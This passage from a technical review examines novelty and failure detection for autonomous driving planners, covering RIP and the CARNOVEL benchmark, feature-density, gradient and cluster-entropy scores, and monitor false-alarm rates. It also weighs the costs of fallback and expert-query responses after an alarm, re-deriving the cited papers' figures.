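Filos and colleagues built a harder benchmark, CARNOVEL, with 27 routes. Seven contain "abnormal" turns, which are not right-angled, four cross hills, five go through roundabouts and eleven run through a busy town. The training data are recordings of CARLA's autopilot, a rule-based driver, in Town 1. Each route has ten trials with different random starting states. A drive succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without an accident or traffic violation. The drives are short, and RIP's averaged between about 100 and 270 metres.

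The benchmark's detection score is the correlation between a model's uncertainty and its infractions, measured over four-second windows. Its recovery score is the percentage of manoeuvres a planner completes in novel scenes where planners without an uncertainty estimate fail.

Filos and colleagues intend the recovery score to be zero for any planner that ignores novelty, but a second copy of a single model would score above zero by luck, because the starting states are random and it would complete some drives that the first copy failed. Their tables give success rates rather than recovery scores. On roundabouts, the success rates imply that RIP's recovery score against the single model is about 28% if RIP completed every drive that the single model completed, and higher if it did not.

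### Success rates

The table gives the percentage of successful drives, with the margins that Filos and colleagues report. The busy-town results come from the paper's appendix.

| Scene | Single model | RIP, best case | RIP, average | RIP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 74.3 ± 11.3 | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 84.3 ± 14.2 | 87.1 ± 14.2 |
| Hills | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 97.5 ± 7.9 | 87.5 ± 13.2 |
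| Roundabouts | 20.0 ± 9.4 | 6.0 ± 9.7 | 38.0 ± 6.3 | 42.0 ± 6.3 |
| Busy town | 47.1 ± 14.5 | 50.9 ± 20.6 | 64.5 ± 23.3 | 62.7 ± 5.2 |

The best-case rule is a useful control because it also uses an ensemble. On roundabouts it completed 6% of drives, fewer than the single model, while the worst-case rule completed 42%. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving weight to the models that score a plan poorly rather than from having more networks. Of the two cautious rules, the average did better on hills, and the worst case did better on turns and roundabouts.

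Filos and colleagues label their margins as standard errors, but on hills and roundabouts each one equals the standard deviation between ten rounds in which the planner drives every route once. For example, ten rounds of five roundabout routes can average 42% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points only if the car completed two routes in nine rounds and three in the other. The standard error of that average is 6.3/√10, or 2 points. Differences between starting states are therefore very unlikely to explain RIP's 22-point gain over the single model.

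A bigger weakness is the small number of routes. If each roundabout drive had independently had a 42% chance of success, the standard deviation between rounds would have been about 22 points instead of 6. Most likely, the car completed the same two routes nearly every time and failed the other three. The single model completed exactly one route in eight of its ten rounds. The rise from 20% to 42% therefore probably reflects about one more completed roundabout route, which is weak evidence about roundabouts in general.

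### Comparisons with the earlier planners

Filos and colleagues write that *Learning by Cheating* and the deep imitative model both score almost 0% on roundabouts after scoring almost 100% in Town 2. Their table gives 8% for *Learning by Cheating* and 20% for the deep imitative model. Both drops are still very large, but "almost 0%" understates the deep imitative model's score, which is half of RIP's.

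Part of the fall may also come from CARNOVEL's stricter definition of success. A car that reached its destination after running a red light could pass the earlier tests but not CARNOVEL. Separating the two causes would require each planner's success rate on ordinary Town 1 routes under CARNOVEL's rules, but the paper's tables cover only the four unfamiliar kinds of scene.

According to the abstract, RIP outperforms all the baselines on CARNOVEL. In the busy town, however, the *Learning by Cheating* planner that receives exact information from the simulator completed 65.5% of drives, slightly more than either cautious version of RIP. The comparison is unfair to RIP, which has to work from a laser scan. But the same planner completed only 2.9% of drives on abnormal turns, 5% on hills and none on roundabouts, so exact information about its surroundings did not help it with unfamiliar roads.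 One possible reason is that it takes its directions as one of four commands (follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight), none of which specifies a roundabout exit.

The autopilot that the planners learned from may also limit their scores in the busy town. Filos and colleagues trained every planner on recordings of CARLA's autopilot but do not report how the autopilot performs on CARNOVEL. In the stricter tests of *Learning by Cheating*, it completed only about 60% of drives in dense traffic. If it also crashes often in the busy town, a planner that imitated it perfectly would score badly.

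### Infractions per kilometre

RIP's advantage is less regular when measured by infractions.

| Scene | Single model | RIP, average | RIP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 5.56 ± 4.06 | 7.86 ± 5.70 | 4.91 ± 3.60 |
| Hills | 6.87 ± 4.09 | 0.26 ± 0.54 | 1.83 ± 1.73 |
| Roundabouts | 6.19 ± 4.73 | 5.48 ± 5.56 | 4.32 ± 1.91 |
| Busy town | 8.47 ± 5.22 | 5.86 ± 3.99 | 3.17 ± 2.04 |

The paper's column headings add a factor of one thousandth to the infraction rates, which cannot be right if the rates are per kilometre. Under the worst-case rule, the car drove about 11 kilometres on roundabout routes and failed 29 of its 50 drives. A rate of 4.32 per kilometre means about 47 infractions, whereas a thousandth of that rate would mean less than one. Filos and colleagues also describe 0.26 as infractions per kilometre in their text.

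On abnormal turns, the average rule completed more drives than the single model but had more infractions per kilometre. The worst-case rule had a lower infraction rate than the single model in all four kinds of scene. The reduction is clear on hills and in the busy town, but on turns and roundabouts it is small compared with the margins, even if those margins are also standard deviations.

A planner with a low infraction rate may still handle a scene poorly. On roundabouts, the camera-based planner from *Learning by Cheating* committed 3.70 infractions per kilometre, fewer than RIP, but completed only 8% of its drives. RIP's best result, 0.26 infractions per kilometre on hills, is still about one every four kilometres, which Filos and colleagues consider inadequate for a safety-critical task.

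### Warning of a crash four seconds ahead

To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method in which the method crashed, and recorded its uncertainty four seconds before impact. They based this interval on research into how quickly drivers react to unexpected events. They plotted how accurately the uncertainty predicted a crash at different thresholds.

The variance of RIP's model scores was useful for detecting crashes, but the single model's negative log-likelihood was not. Negative log-likelihood is high when the model assigns a plan low probability as expert driving. This result fits the main argument for an ensemble. It also eases the worry that RIP would miss its own crashes because it would usually choose plans that its models score similarly. However, the comparison is not quite equal because each method was tested on its own crashes.

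The test provides almost no evidence about false alarms in ordinary driving. Filos and colleagues describe how they selected crashes but mention no matching set of uneventful drives. If the 50 crashes were the only cases, "accuracy" would be the share of them that set off the alarm, and an alarm that was always on would score 100%. Even if the cases also included some safe scenes from CARNOVEL, the result would not show how often the variance is high on familiar streets.

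The crashes also all happened on CARNOVEL, so the test cannot show whether high variance signals danger or just an unfamiliar scene. If variance stayed high throughout every roundabout, it would precede each crash there, but it would also be high on the successful drives. A better test would record variance throughout three groups of drives: crashes in unfamiliar scenes, successful drives in the same scenes, and ordinary drives in Town 1.

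The false-alarm rate would have to be very low. An hour of driving contains 900 four-second windows, so a threshold exceeded in 1% of safe windows would give nine false alarms an hour. Filos and colleagues set AdaRIP's alarm threshold to keep missed detections at a chosen level, which does not limit the number of false alarms.

Detection did not always lead to recovery. Filos and colleagues show examples in which RIP's uncertainty rises in an unfamiliar scene but the car still fails to complete the manoeuvre. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

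### Predicting recorded drives in nuScenes

Filos and colleagues also ran an open-loop test of RIP, without goals, on real recordings from nuScenes, using 2,073 scenes from Boston and 1,189 from Singapore. They measured the average distance between the predicted path and the vehicle's actual path. The single model's error was 3.64 metres in Boston and 3.82 in Singapore. RIP's worst-case rule reduced these errors by about a tenth, to 3.29 and 3.43, and its average rule reduced them to 3.39 and 3.48.

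The nuScenes results cannot test distribution shift, because the organisers of the prediction challenge had already divided the scenes into training and test sets. The test scenes were new recordings but not necessarily new kinds of scene. The results show that RIP predicts held-out driving somewhat better than a single model does, but not whether it recognises or handles unfamiliar situations.

The table also includes three other prediction methods, with figures that Filos and colleagues copied from earlier work. Each of these methods has the same errors for Boston as for Singapore, so the figures are probably overall averages and a poor basis for comparing methods city by city.

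### Later use of the benchmark

No independent rerun of RIP on CARNOVEL appears to have been published. Repeating the experiment takes some work because the *OATomobile* library runs on CARLA 0.9.6 and was last updated in July 2023, and users must supply the trained models for its example code.

The closest study to a re-evaluation is by Samsami and colleagues, who studied stuck cars. They collected new data in Town 1 and tested RIP there and in Town 2, counting a car as stuck if it hardly moved for at least 15 seconds. Their data and tasks differ from CARNOVEL's, and neither town has a roundabout, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 2020 figures.

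In *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a different planner on CARNOVEL. Their figures for RIP match the 2020 worst-case results, including the margins, so the team evidently copied them. Their planner completed 82.9% of drives on abnormal turns, 76.4% in the busy town, 100% on hills and 80% on roundabouts. It has neither an ensemble nor a novelty score. It predicts several possible goals from the camera image, places them relative to a curve drawn through the route's waypoints, and uses a model of the car's motion to compute how to reach them.

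On roundabouts, Francis and colleagues' cars reached their destinations about twice as often as RIP's. This suggests that supplying the shape of the road helped more there than measuring uncertainty did, but the comparison may not be fair. Their cars travelled 126 metres on average on roundabouts, compared with 217 for RIP, while the distances nearly match on hills and abnormal turns. In its failed drives, RIP may have missed the exit and kept circling, or the two teams may have used different roundabout routes.

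## Other novelty scores and how well they work on recorded driving

RIP's variance requires several trained models, and the CARNOVEL tests could not show how often it would be high in ordinary driving. Other novelty scores need only one model. Researchers can test them without a simulator, on recordings that include scenes from places missing from the training data. On Shifts, a large test of this kind, several scores have an AUROC barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the best has 71%.

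### Likelihood, feature density and reconstruction error

The simplest score is the negative log-likelihood of the plan, the single-model score that failed to warn of crashes on CARNOVEL. It uses the density q(y | x), which measures how likely a plan is in a given scene and has no term for how usual the scene is. If a planner picks positions near the centre of the distributions its network outputs, the log-density of each coordinate is about −log(σ√2π), where σ is the spread. That is 1.4 for a spread of 0.1 metres and −0.9 for one metre. The score then depends on little more than the spread, which can be narrow even when the model encounters a roundabout for the first time.

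The planner in *Mimir* learns such a spread explicitly. It predicts a goal point four seconds ahead and a scale *b* for each coordinate of that point, trained with the loss log(2b) + |error|/b. For errors of a given size, the loss is lowest when *b* equals that size, so *b* comes to match the typical error in scenes like the training scenes. The planner can then give less weight to a goal with a large *b*, but training does not force *b* to grow in scenes unlike the training data.

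Another novelty score is the likelihood of what happens next. *DRARL* (2025) applies this to disengagements, when automated driving ends and a person takes over. A model trained on the system's past drives predicts a range of steering angles and accelerations, and the method uses these to compute where the vehicle may be some frames later. If the vehicle's actual state has too low a probability, the method marks it as OOD.

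Feature density comes closer to measuring how usual a scene is. Before a driving network outputs a plan, it turns the scene into lists of numbers, called features or a latent representation. Engineers run the training scenes through the network and fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions, to the features. A new scene gets a high novelty score if its features have low density under the mixture. But if every training road was dry, nothing in training makes the network encode ice, and the features of an icy road may resemble those of a dry one.

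Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it on familiar data and expect larger errors on unfamiliar data. But the error also depends on how complicated the input is, which *Forecasting the Past* identifies as the main weakness of such methods. For example, a car driving straight at constant speed is easy to reconstruct even in a city absent from the training data, while a car weaving through a familiar car park is hard to reconstruct.

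World models, which predict how a scene will develop, have a similar problem. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) uses the prediction error of a small world model as a "surprise" score. The score ranks unprotected turns and crosswalks above lane-following and stationary traffic. That helps engineers find complicated scenes in a large set of recordings, but most crosswalks are not novel. A larger version in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) predicts a compact representation of the last 20 time steps of a scene from the first 30. The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted representation and that of what followed, so a vehicle could compute it only after those 20 steps had passed.

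Waiting for the outcome helps when the change is invisible. In an example from *When World Models Lie* (2026), a car enters a slippery zone and travels farther in each time step than its world model predicts. The prediction error rises sharply, and the method responds by planning for a wider range of outcomes. Another score in the comparison comes from a separate network trained on the world model's predictions. It measures whether that network is consistent with itself, and the network can be consistent even when the world model is wrong.

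### The spread of sampled plans

A diffusion model makes a plan by starting from random numbers and removing noise from them in steps. Different random numbers lead to different plans, so one model can produce many. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, a CARLA planner that draws 128 two-second plans at every moment. It calculates the speed each plan requires and uses the variance of these speeds to measure uncertainty. The extra plans take almost no extra time on a graphics card. EnDfuser runs at 29 frames per second, compared with 33 for TransFuser++, the planner it is based on.

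Despite the name "ensemble diffusion", all 128 plans come from one trained network. Their spread measures how varied the network's learned distribution is in that scene. The spread can be high at a familiar kind of junction, where the right speed depends on what another driver does, and low in a new scene. Wintel and colleagues note that the variance cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and they report no AUROC for novelty.

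They inspected the 100 most uncertain moments on 36 routes, all in towns that appear in the training data. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other road users, and in the other 17 they could find no visible cause for the uncertainty. Seven of the 100 scenes included a collision.

Wintel and colleagues also made the car brake whenever the variance exceeded 0.4. On LAV, a CARLA benchmark with two towns held out of training, the average driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1, and collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. On the 36 routes in familiar towns, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more drives ran out of time and the driving score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9. Scores varied by four to six points between runs, so neither change in score means much. The paper also reports that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames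 on the familiar-town routes, which is fewer than seven frames. Braking in so few frames could hardly prevent many collisions, so either the percentage is a misprint or the drop in collisions on those routes is mostly chance.

Sampled futures can also be too similar. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) compares 16 samples from a video world model with what happened. If the real outcome came from the same distribution as the samples, it would be the lowest or highest of the 17 values in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. It actually fell outside the samples' range in 28 to 61% of cases, depending on the model. The benchmark tests video generators, not planners, but a planner with samples this narrow would appear confident too often.

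### Real traffic from new cities

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) presents 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the Russian company Yandex's self-driving cars. Each scene contains a detailed map and the positions and speeds of the surrounding road users. A model receives the first five seconds and predicts where other vehicles will go in the next five. The standard training set has 388,406 scenes, all from Moscow without rain or snow. Of the 36,804 test scenes, 26,865 match those conditions. The other 9,939, or 27%, come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and some include rain, sleet or snow.

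The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the two groups of test scenes. The RIP figures come from Malinin and colleagues, who adapted the method to prediction with two kinds of network. The other figures come from *Forecasting the Past*.

| Score | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| RIP with a simple recurrent network, one model | 52.8% |
| RIP with a simple recurrent network, five models | 52.1% |
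| RIP with deep imitative models, one model | 51.8% |
| RIP with deep imitative models, five models | 50.9% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 50.0% |
| Gaussian mixture in latent features | 56.8% |
| Gradient score | 71.0% |
| Loss of the same model that supplies the gradient | 51.0% |

The new cities did make prediction harder. The average error of the five recurrent networks, weighted by their confidence in each predicted path, rose from 1.03 metres on familiar scenes to 1.30 on shifted ones. The networks' uncertainty still failed to separate the two groups of scenes. Malinin and colleagues suggest that irreducible uncertainty about other drivers may be high in every scene and hide the difference. Their choice of recordings may also have contributed. They favoured scenes in which Yandex's own prediction system had made mistakes, so many of the Moscow scenes are hard too.

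The near-chance figures are weaker evidence against RIP's alarm than they look. RIP's variance needs at least two models, but the adapted score also works with one, so it must measure something else, at least in part. On another task in the same dataset, predicting air temperature from weather measurements, disagreement between models, measured as the variance of their mean predictions, detected new climates and seasons with an AUROC of 78%. Total uncertainty, which adds the spread each model predicts, had an AUROC of only 66% but was slightly better at finding large errors.

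The test also counts every scene from Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor as novel, although some of them must look much like Moscow. If half of the shifted scenes were impossible to tell from familiar ones and a detector recognised the other half perfectly, its AUROC would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. Nobody knows the real share of indistinguishable scenes, so 71% could be a mediocre result or close to the best possible.

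Shifts is indirect evidence for planners because its models predict other people's driving, much of which doesn't affect the car's own plan. Wang and colleagues warn that better motion prediction does not necessarily improve the whole driving system, and the same is probably true of better detection of unusual motion. The models also receive no images, so snow can affect the score only through how vehicles move or how well the sensors tracked them.

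### The gradient score, step by step

The natural measure of a prediction model's trouble with a scene is its error, but the error is only known once the future has happened. *Forecasting the Past* gets round this by setting the model a prediction task whose answer the car has already recorded:

1. Start with a trained prediction model and keep its encoder, the part that turns a vehicle's past path and the map into features. The encoder stays unchanged from here on.
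2. Split the observed past in two. On Shifts, the past has 25 positions, so the first part has 12 and the second 13.
3. Stretch both parts by interpolation to the lengths the original model uses for its input and its output.
4. Train a new decoder to predict the second part from the encoder's features of the first. It outputs a mixture of normal distributions, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the path the vehicle actually took.
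5. While driving, compute this loss for the latest observations, then compute its gradient with respect to the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer. The novelty score is the length of that gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared components.

The gradient measures how steeply the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. Computing it doesn't update the model or change its original predictions.

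Two predictions with nearly the same loss can have very different gradients, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the decoder predicts one coordinate with a normal distribution centred on *m* with spread σ, and the vehicle was really at *s*. Up to a constant, the loss is (s − m)²/(2σ²) + log σ, and the size of its gradient with respect to *m* is |s − m|/σ². If the prediction is one metre off and the spread is one metre, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. If the prediction is half a metre off and the spread is 0.25 metres, the loss is 0.61 but the gradient is 8, because the prediction is closer to the truth but much too confident. The real score also includes the gradients for the spreads and the mixture weights, and the paper does not test whether overconfidence is what separates the cities on Shifts.

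The comparison with the Gaussian mixture is fair because both scores use the same trained encoder. Performance depends heavily on which gradient is used. The AUROC was 60.2% for the gradient taken at the features that enter the decoder and 58.7% for the gradient taken over all the model's parameters. For an ordinary autoencoder, the last-layer gradient was no better than chance. The researchers compared these variants on Shifts itself. Choosing the best one on the same data could inflate its result slightly, but is very unlikely to account for its eleven-point lead over the next best.

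### Removed manoeuvres and simulated crashes

On Argoverse, another collection of recorded traffic, the researchers removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and tested whether the gradient score detected them as novel. Its AUROCs were 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2%, compared with 61.0%, 55.2% and 70.8% for the best of three standard methods.

But novel scenes often had smaller gradients on Argoverse, whereas they had larger ones on Shifts. The paper suggests that the model had not trained properly after losing so much of its data, and reports that the Argoverse results also varied more between runs. Since the AUROC was above 50% despite this reversal, the evaluation presumably counted a small gradient as the sign of novelty. If the alarm were set for large gradients, as the Shifts results would suggest, the AUROC of 71.3% would become 28.7%. An engineer who does not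 yet have examples of the novel scenes cannot know whether to set the alarm for large or small gradients.

The highest figures come from Highway, a simple traffic simulator. The researchers trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of imitating an expert. They trained the gradient method on 10,000 of the policy's collision-free drives, and computed the score in 1,000 safe episodes and in 1,000 crashes one second before impact. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% for intersections and 95.8% for roundabouts. An autoencoder did equally well at merging but reached only 64.3% at intersections and 85.1% at roundabouts.

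These tests measured crash detection rather than novelty detection, and a vehicle's movements may already look abnormal one second before impact. A warning at that point also leaves almost no time to react, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking. Computing the score adds only about three milliseconds.

### How rare novel scenes change the result

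Half of the Highway episodes were crashes, and 27% of the Shifts test scenes were novel. Both would be far rarer on the road, so a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct at the same AUROC.

Suppose the scores of familiar and novel scenes follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and engineers set the threshold to catch half of the novel scenes. The false alarm rate on familiar scenes is then 21.7% at an AUROC of 71% and 0.66% at an AUROC of 96%. The table shows what happens in 10,000 scenes.

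| Novel scenes | Caught | False alarms, AUROC 71% | Alarms that are right | False alarms, AUROC 96% | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2,500 | 1,085 | 70% | 33 | 99% |
| 27%, as in Shifts | 1,350 | 1,584 | 46% | 49 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 2,167 | 0.2% | 66 | 7% |

If one scene in 1,000 is novel, the detector with the higher AUROC gives 13 false alarms for every correct alarm and misses half of the novel scenes. Real scores may not be normally distributed, and the exact figures depend on how often familiar scenes get the very highest scores, which AUROC does not measure.

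### Monitors for end-to-end and language-based planners

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested feature density on the end-to-end planner VAD, using recordings from nuScenes. The paper counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. By this measure, VAD failed in 31% of 5,119 moments. Density in the camera features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 50.0%, and density in the bird's-eye-view features with an AUROC of 52.6%. Unusual features were therefore almost no guide to VAD's errors on ordinary roads. The recordings contain no deliberate shift, so the result leaves open whether density detects novel scenes. Density predicted large errors better in a network that draws lane maps, with an AUROC of 72.9%.

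Advani and colleagues did much better with small networks trained on examples of failure. One that received VAD's internal planning features reached an AUROC of 84.4%. Another received only the car's motion, the navigation command and the plan, and reached 90.0%; adding the internal features did not improve it. Part of this success comes from the test itself, which also uses the plan to define failure. When failure meant passing within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, the AUROC was about 70%. Such a monitor also needs labelled failures, which are hard to get for scenes nobody has recorded.

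Their results show that a high AUROC can be misleading. When failure meant ending up with the wrong heading, the navigation command alone predicted it with an AUROC of 79.5%. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the command mostly separated turns from straight driving. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. A novelty score tested on recordings that mix turns and straight driving could get a high AUROC in the same way.

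Some monitors use language models. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the proposed plan onto the front camera image and asks a vision-language model whether the plan is safe. Calibration on labelled examples gives an upper limit on the probability of missing an unsafe plan. That limit holds only if the later drives come from the same distribution as the examples, and an OOD scene breaks that assumption.

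Vision-language-action planners output a written explanation along with each plan, so a monitor can compare the two. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of explanations and plans from Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's open planner of this type. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because the explanation cited something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the plan. Seven of those 26 plans were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

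Their best monitor gives a language model the explanation, the plan and the plan's position relative to the lane. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans. The better of two versions of a monitor based on reconstruction error, trained on about 126,000 camera images, flagged three. Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes. The language-based monitor flagged between seven and ten of them, depending on the language model, while the two reconstruction versions flagged one and two. All these tests used explanations that people had checked. If an unfamiliar scene leads the planner to a wrong explanation and a plan that follows it, the monitor has no mismatch to detect.

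These monitors' alarms are also less reliable when unsafe plans are rare. Besides its seven correct alarms, the best monitor raised 18 false ones on the 91 safe plans, so 28% of its alarms were correct. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

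## What to do after an alarm: fall back, ask an expert or update the planner

After an alarm, the car can switch to a prepared safer plan, hand over to a person, or adjust the planner and plan again. Hodge and colleagues want engineers to decide on the response before deployment, including the immediate action and the steps that correct the cause.

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tests two of these responses on the same planner. Replacing uncertain plans with safer ones cut the planner's score by more than a quarter, while adjusting the network's weights during the drive raised it by about two points.

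### Cluster entropy

The planner in these tests, Hydra-MDP, works from cameras and a laser scanner. It has a fixed list of 8,192 four-second plans. For each one it predicts the five sub-scores of NAVSIM's PDM score, and it outputs the plan with the best combined prediction. Hydra-MDP is a single network, so it has no variance between models to use as a novelty score, as RIP does. Sima and colleagues instead measure how widely its predicted scores spread over five driving directions:

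1. Draw 100 plans from the list at random, favouring those that score well on average across many scenes.
2. Choose five of the 100 as reference plans: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. Assign each of the 100 plans to the nearest reference plan, which gives five clusters.
4. Add up the predicted scores in each cluster and divide by the total, so that the clusters have shares p₁ to p₅ that sum to 1.
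5. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅), with natural logarithms.

This cluster entropy ranges from 0, when one direction has the whole score, to log 5 (about 1.61), when all five have equal shares. The alarm threshold is 0.8, about half the maximum.

Splitting the score evenly between two directions gives a cluster entropy of log 2, or 0.69, which raises no alarm even if one direction leads into oncoming traffic. If a third direction receives 3% of the score and the other two share the rest equally, the entropy rises to 0.81 and triggers the alarm. An empty car park where all five directions are safe could produce the highest possible entropy. Like the spread of sampled plans in a diffusion model, cluster entropy cannot distinguish a lack of training data from a scene that allows several good plans.

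### Two in three alarms are false

Sima and colleagues tested the alarm on navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set of 12,146 recorded moments, or frames. They report that Hydra-MDP's plan failed in 15.6% of frames. Cluster entropy caught 62.8% of the failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly.

These figures imply a false-alarm rate of 24%. In 1,000 frames, 156 plans fail, and the alarm catches 98 of them. An accuracy of 73.6% means 736 correct judgements, so 638 of the 844 successful plans raise no alarm and the other 206 raise a false one. Of the 304 alarms, 98 (32%) are correct.

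The table compares this result with semantic entropy, a variant that groups plans by their predicted sub-scores instead of their direction. The last two columns are calculated from the others in the same way.

| Score and threshold | Failures caught | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster entropy, 0.8 | 62.8% | 73.6% | 24% | 32% |
| Semantic entropy, 0.2 | 75.2% | 61.9% | 41% | 26% |
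| Semantic entropy, 0.8 | 62.5% | 72.2% | 26% | 31% |
| Semantic entropy, 1.4 | 10.9% | 82.5% | 4% | 32% |
| No alarm, ever | 0% | 84.4% | 0% | – |

Raising the semantic entropy threshold from 0.8 to 1.4 made alarms much rarer but hardly more reliable. Accuracy is a poor measure of these monitors because one that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy in the table.

The researchers also tried an uncertainty estimate on TransFuser, a simpler planner that outputs one plan. The network learns to produce this estimate along with the plan. It did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of successful plans than of failed ones at every threshold they tested.

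Sima and colleagues count a plan as failed if its PDM score is 0, but their detection results are hard to reconcile with that definition. If 15.6% of plans scored 0, the average score could not exceed 84.4, yet they report an average of 90.3 for Hydra-MDP. Given its sub-scores for collisions and for staying on the road, at most 3.8% of plans could have scored 0. The detection test may therefore have also counted milder faults as failures. If only 3.8% of plans failed and the alarm kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 9% of its alarms would be right.

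### What the fallback did to the score

For the fallback, Sima and colleagues picked the 20 plans from Hydra-MDP's list that had the highest average scores across scenes. After an alarm, the car follows whichever of the 20 is closest to its original plan. The table shows the navtest results for this fallback and for test-time training, which adjusts the network's weights during the drive.

| Version | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
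|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP alone | 98.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| With fallback, semantic entropy | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 10.4 | 65.3 |
| With test-time training, cluster entropy | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The fallback made the car safer but almost stopped it. Across the four uncertainty measures tested, progress was below 15 and the total score was between 63 and 66. With cluster entropy as the alarm, progress fell to 8.2 and the total was 64.2. A probable reason is that the fallback plans were chosen to score well on average, regardless of the scene. Such a plan has to avoid obstacles in any position, and the easiest way to do that is to drive slowly or stand still.

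The alarm rate does not explain why progress falls from 86.5 to 8.2. In the detection results, cluster entropy flags about 30% of frames, and the paper's supplement confirms that the fallback runs only on flagged frames, though it gives no alarm rate. Even if every replaced plan went from full progress to none, average progress would still be at least 56, because the other 70% of plans would not change. For progress to fall to 8.2, the fallback would have to replace about 90% of plans. The reported total of 64.2 is also slightly too high for its parts, since the formula gives 61.8 with progress at 8.2 and perfect marks for everything else. The size of the fall therefore remains unexplained, although very cautious plans plausibly lower the score.

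Sima and colleagues argue that a better detector leads to a lower score because it triggers the cautious fallback more often. Consistent with this, cluster entropy detected more failures than semantic entropy and scored lower with the fallback. But the weakest of the four detectors, which measures how much Hydra-MDP's five predicted sub-scores disagree about the plans, had the lowest score, 63.1.

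Another hand-designed correction also did badly. The planner UniAD can adjust its plan during the drive to reduce a penalty defined by engineers, such as one for coming close to a predicted obstacle. This step lowered its score from 83.4 to 75.2. Progress fell, as did the sub-scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

### When a fallback pays

Whether a fallback is worthwhile depends on how accurate the detector is, how often plans fail, and how much harm the fallback prevents or causes. Let *p* be the share of plans that would fail, *d* the share of failing plans that the alarm catches, and *f* the share of good plans that it flags. Let *A* be the average harm that the fallback prevents when it replaces a failing plan, and *I* the average harm it causes when it interrupts a good one.

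Plans without an alarm go ahead as before, so they cancel out of the comparison. Among all plans, a share *p·d* are failures that the fallback replaces, and a share (1 − *p*)·*f* are good plans that it interrupts. The fallback pays when

p · d · A > (1 − p) · f · I

or, rearranged, when

A / I > (1 − p) · f / (p · d)

With cluster entropy's detection results, the right-hand side is 206/98, or 2.1, so replacing a failing plan must prevent at least 2.1 times as much harm as interrupting a good plan causes. The required ratio rises to about 10 if 3.8% of plans fail, and to about 3,900 if one plan in 10,000 fails.

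In the PDM score, a car that stands still safely and comfortably gets 7/12 of the points, or 58 out of 100. Replacing a plan that would have scored 0 therefore gains 58 points, while replacing one that would have scored 95 loses 37. The fallback breaks even at about 1.6 false alarms for each correct one. This alarm exceeds that ratio, so using it lowers the score even if the fallback never fails. However, the PDM score penalizes collisions too lightly to decide whether the alarm is worth having. On a road it could be, because a serious collision is much worse than a few seconds' delay.

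*A* also depends on whether the fallback works in the scenes that trigger it. If stopping prevents harm in only half of them, *A* is half as large and the detector has to be twice as good. A gentler response lowers *I* but may also lower *A*.

### Asking an expert and learning from the answer

AdaRIP, the adaptive version of RIP, queries an expert for a plan when RIP's variance for the chosen plan exceeds the threshold, and the car follows the expert's plan. It then stores the scene with that plan and updates the models on everything stored so far. The variance should fall as examples accumulate, so expert queries should become less frequent.

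Filos and colleagues tested this on the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst, with CARLA's autopilot as the expert. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. They present the result as curves and examples, and don't describe a comparison with asking at random moments. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the variance was a good guide to when to ask, or whether any extra demonstrations from those scenes would have helped as much.

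The AdaRIP paper lists two unsolved weaknesses. The method needs many demonstrations, and it is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. For example, a car could learn to handle roundabouts and get worse at ordinary junctions. Detecting this would require testing the updated planner again in the training town, but the reported success rates cover only the new tasks.

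The simulated expert, an autopilot, also responds immediately, whereas a passenger who has been reading needs time to understand the scene. Filos and colleagues allow a default safe policy to replace the human driver, but then the car learns nothing from the alarm and the cost inequality applies again.

### Changing the weights during the drive

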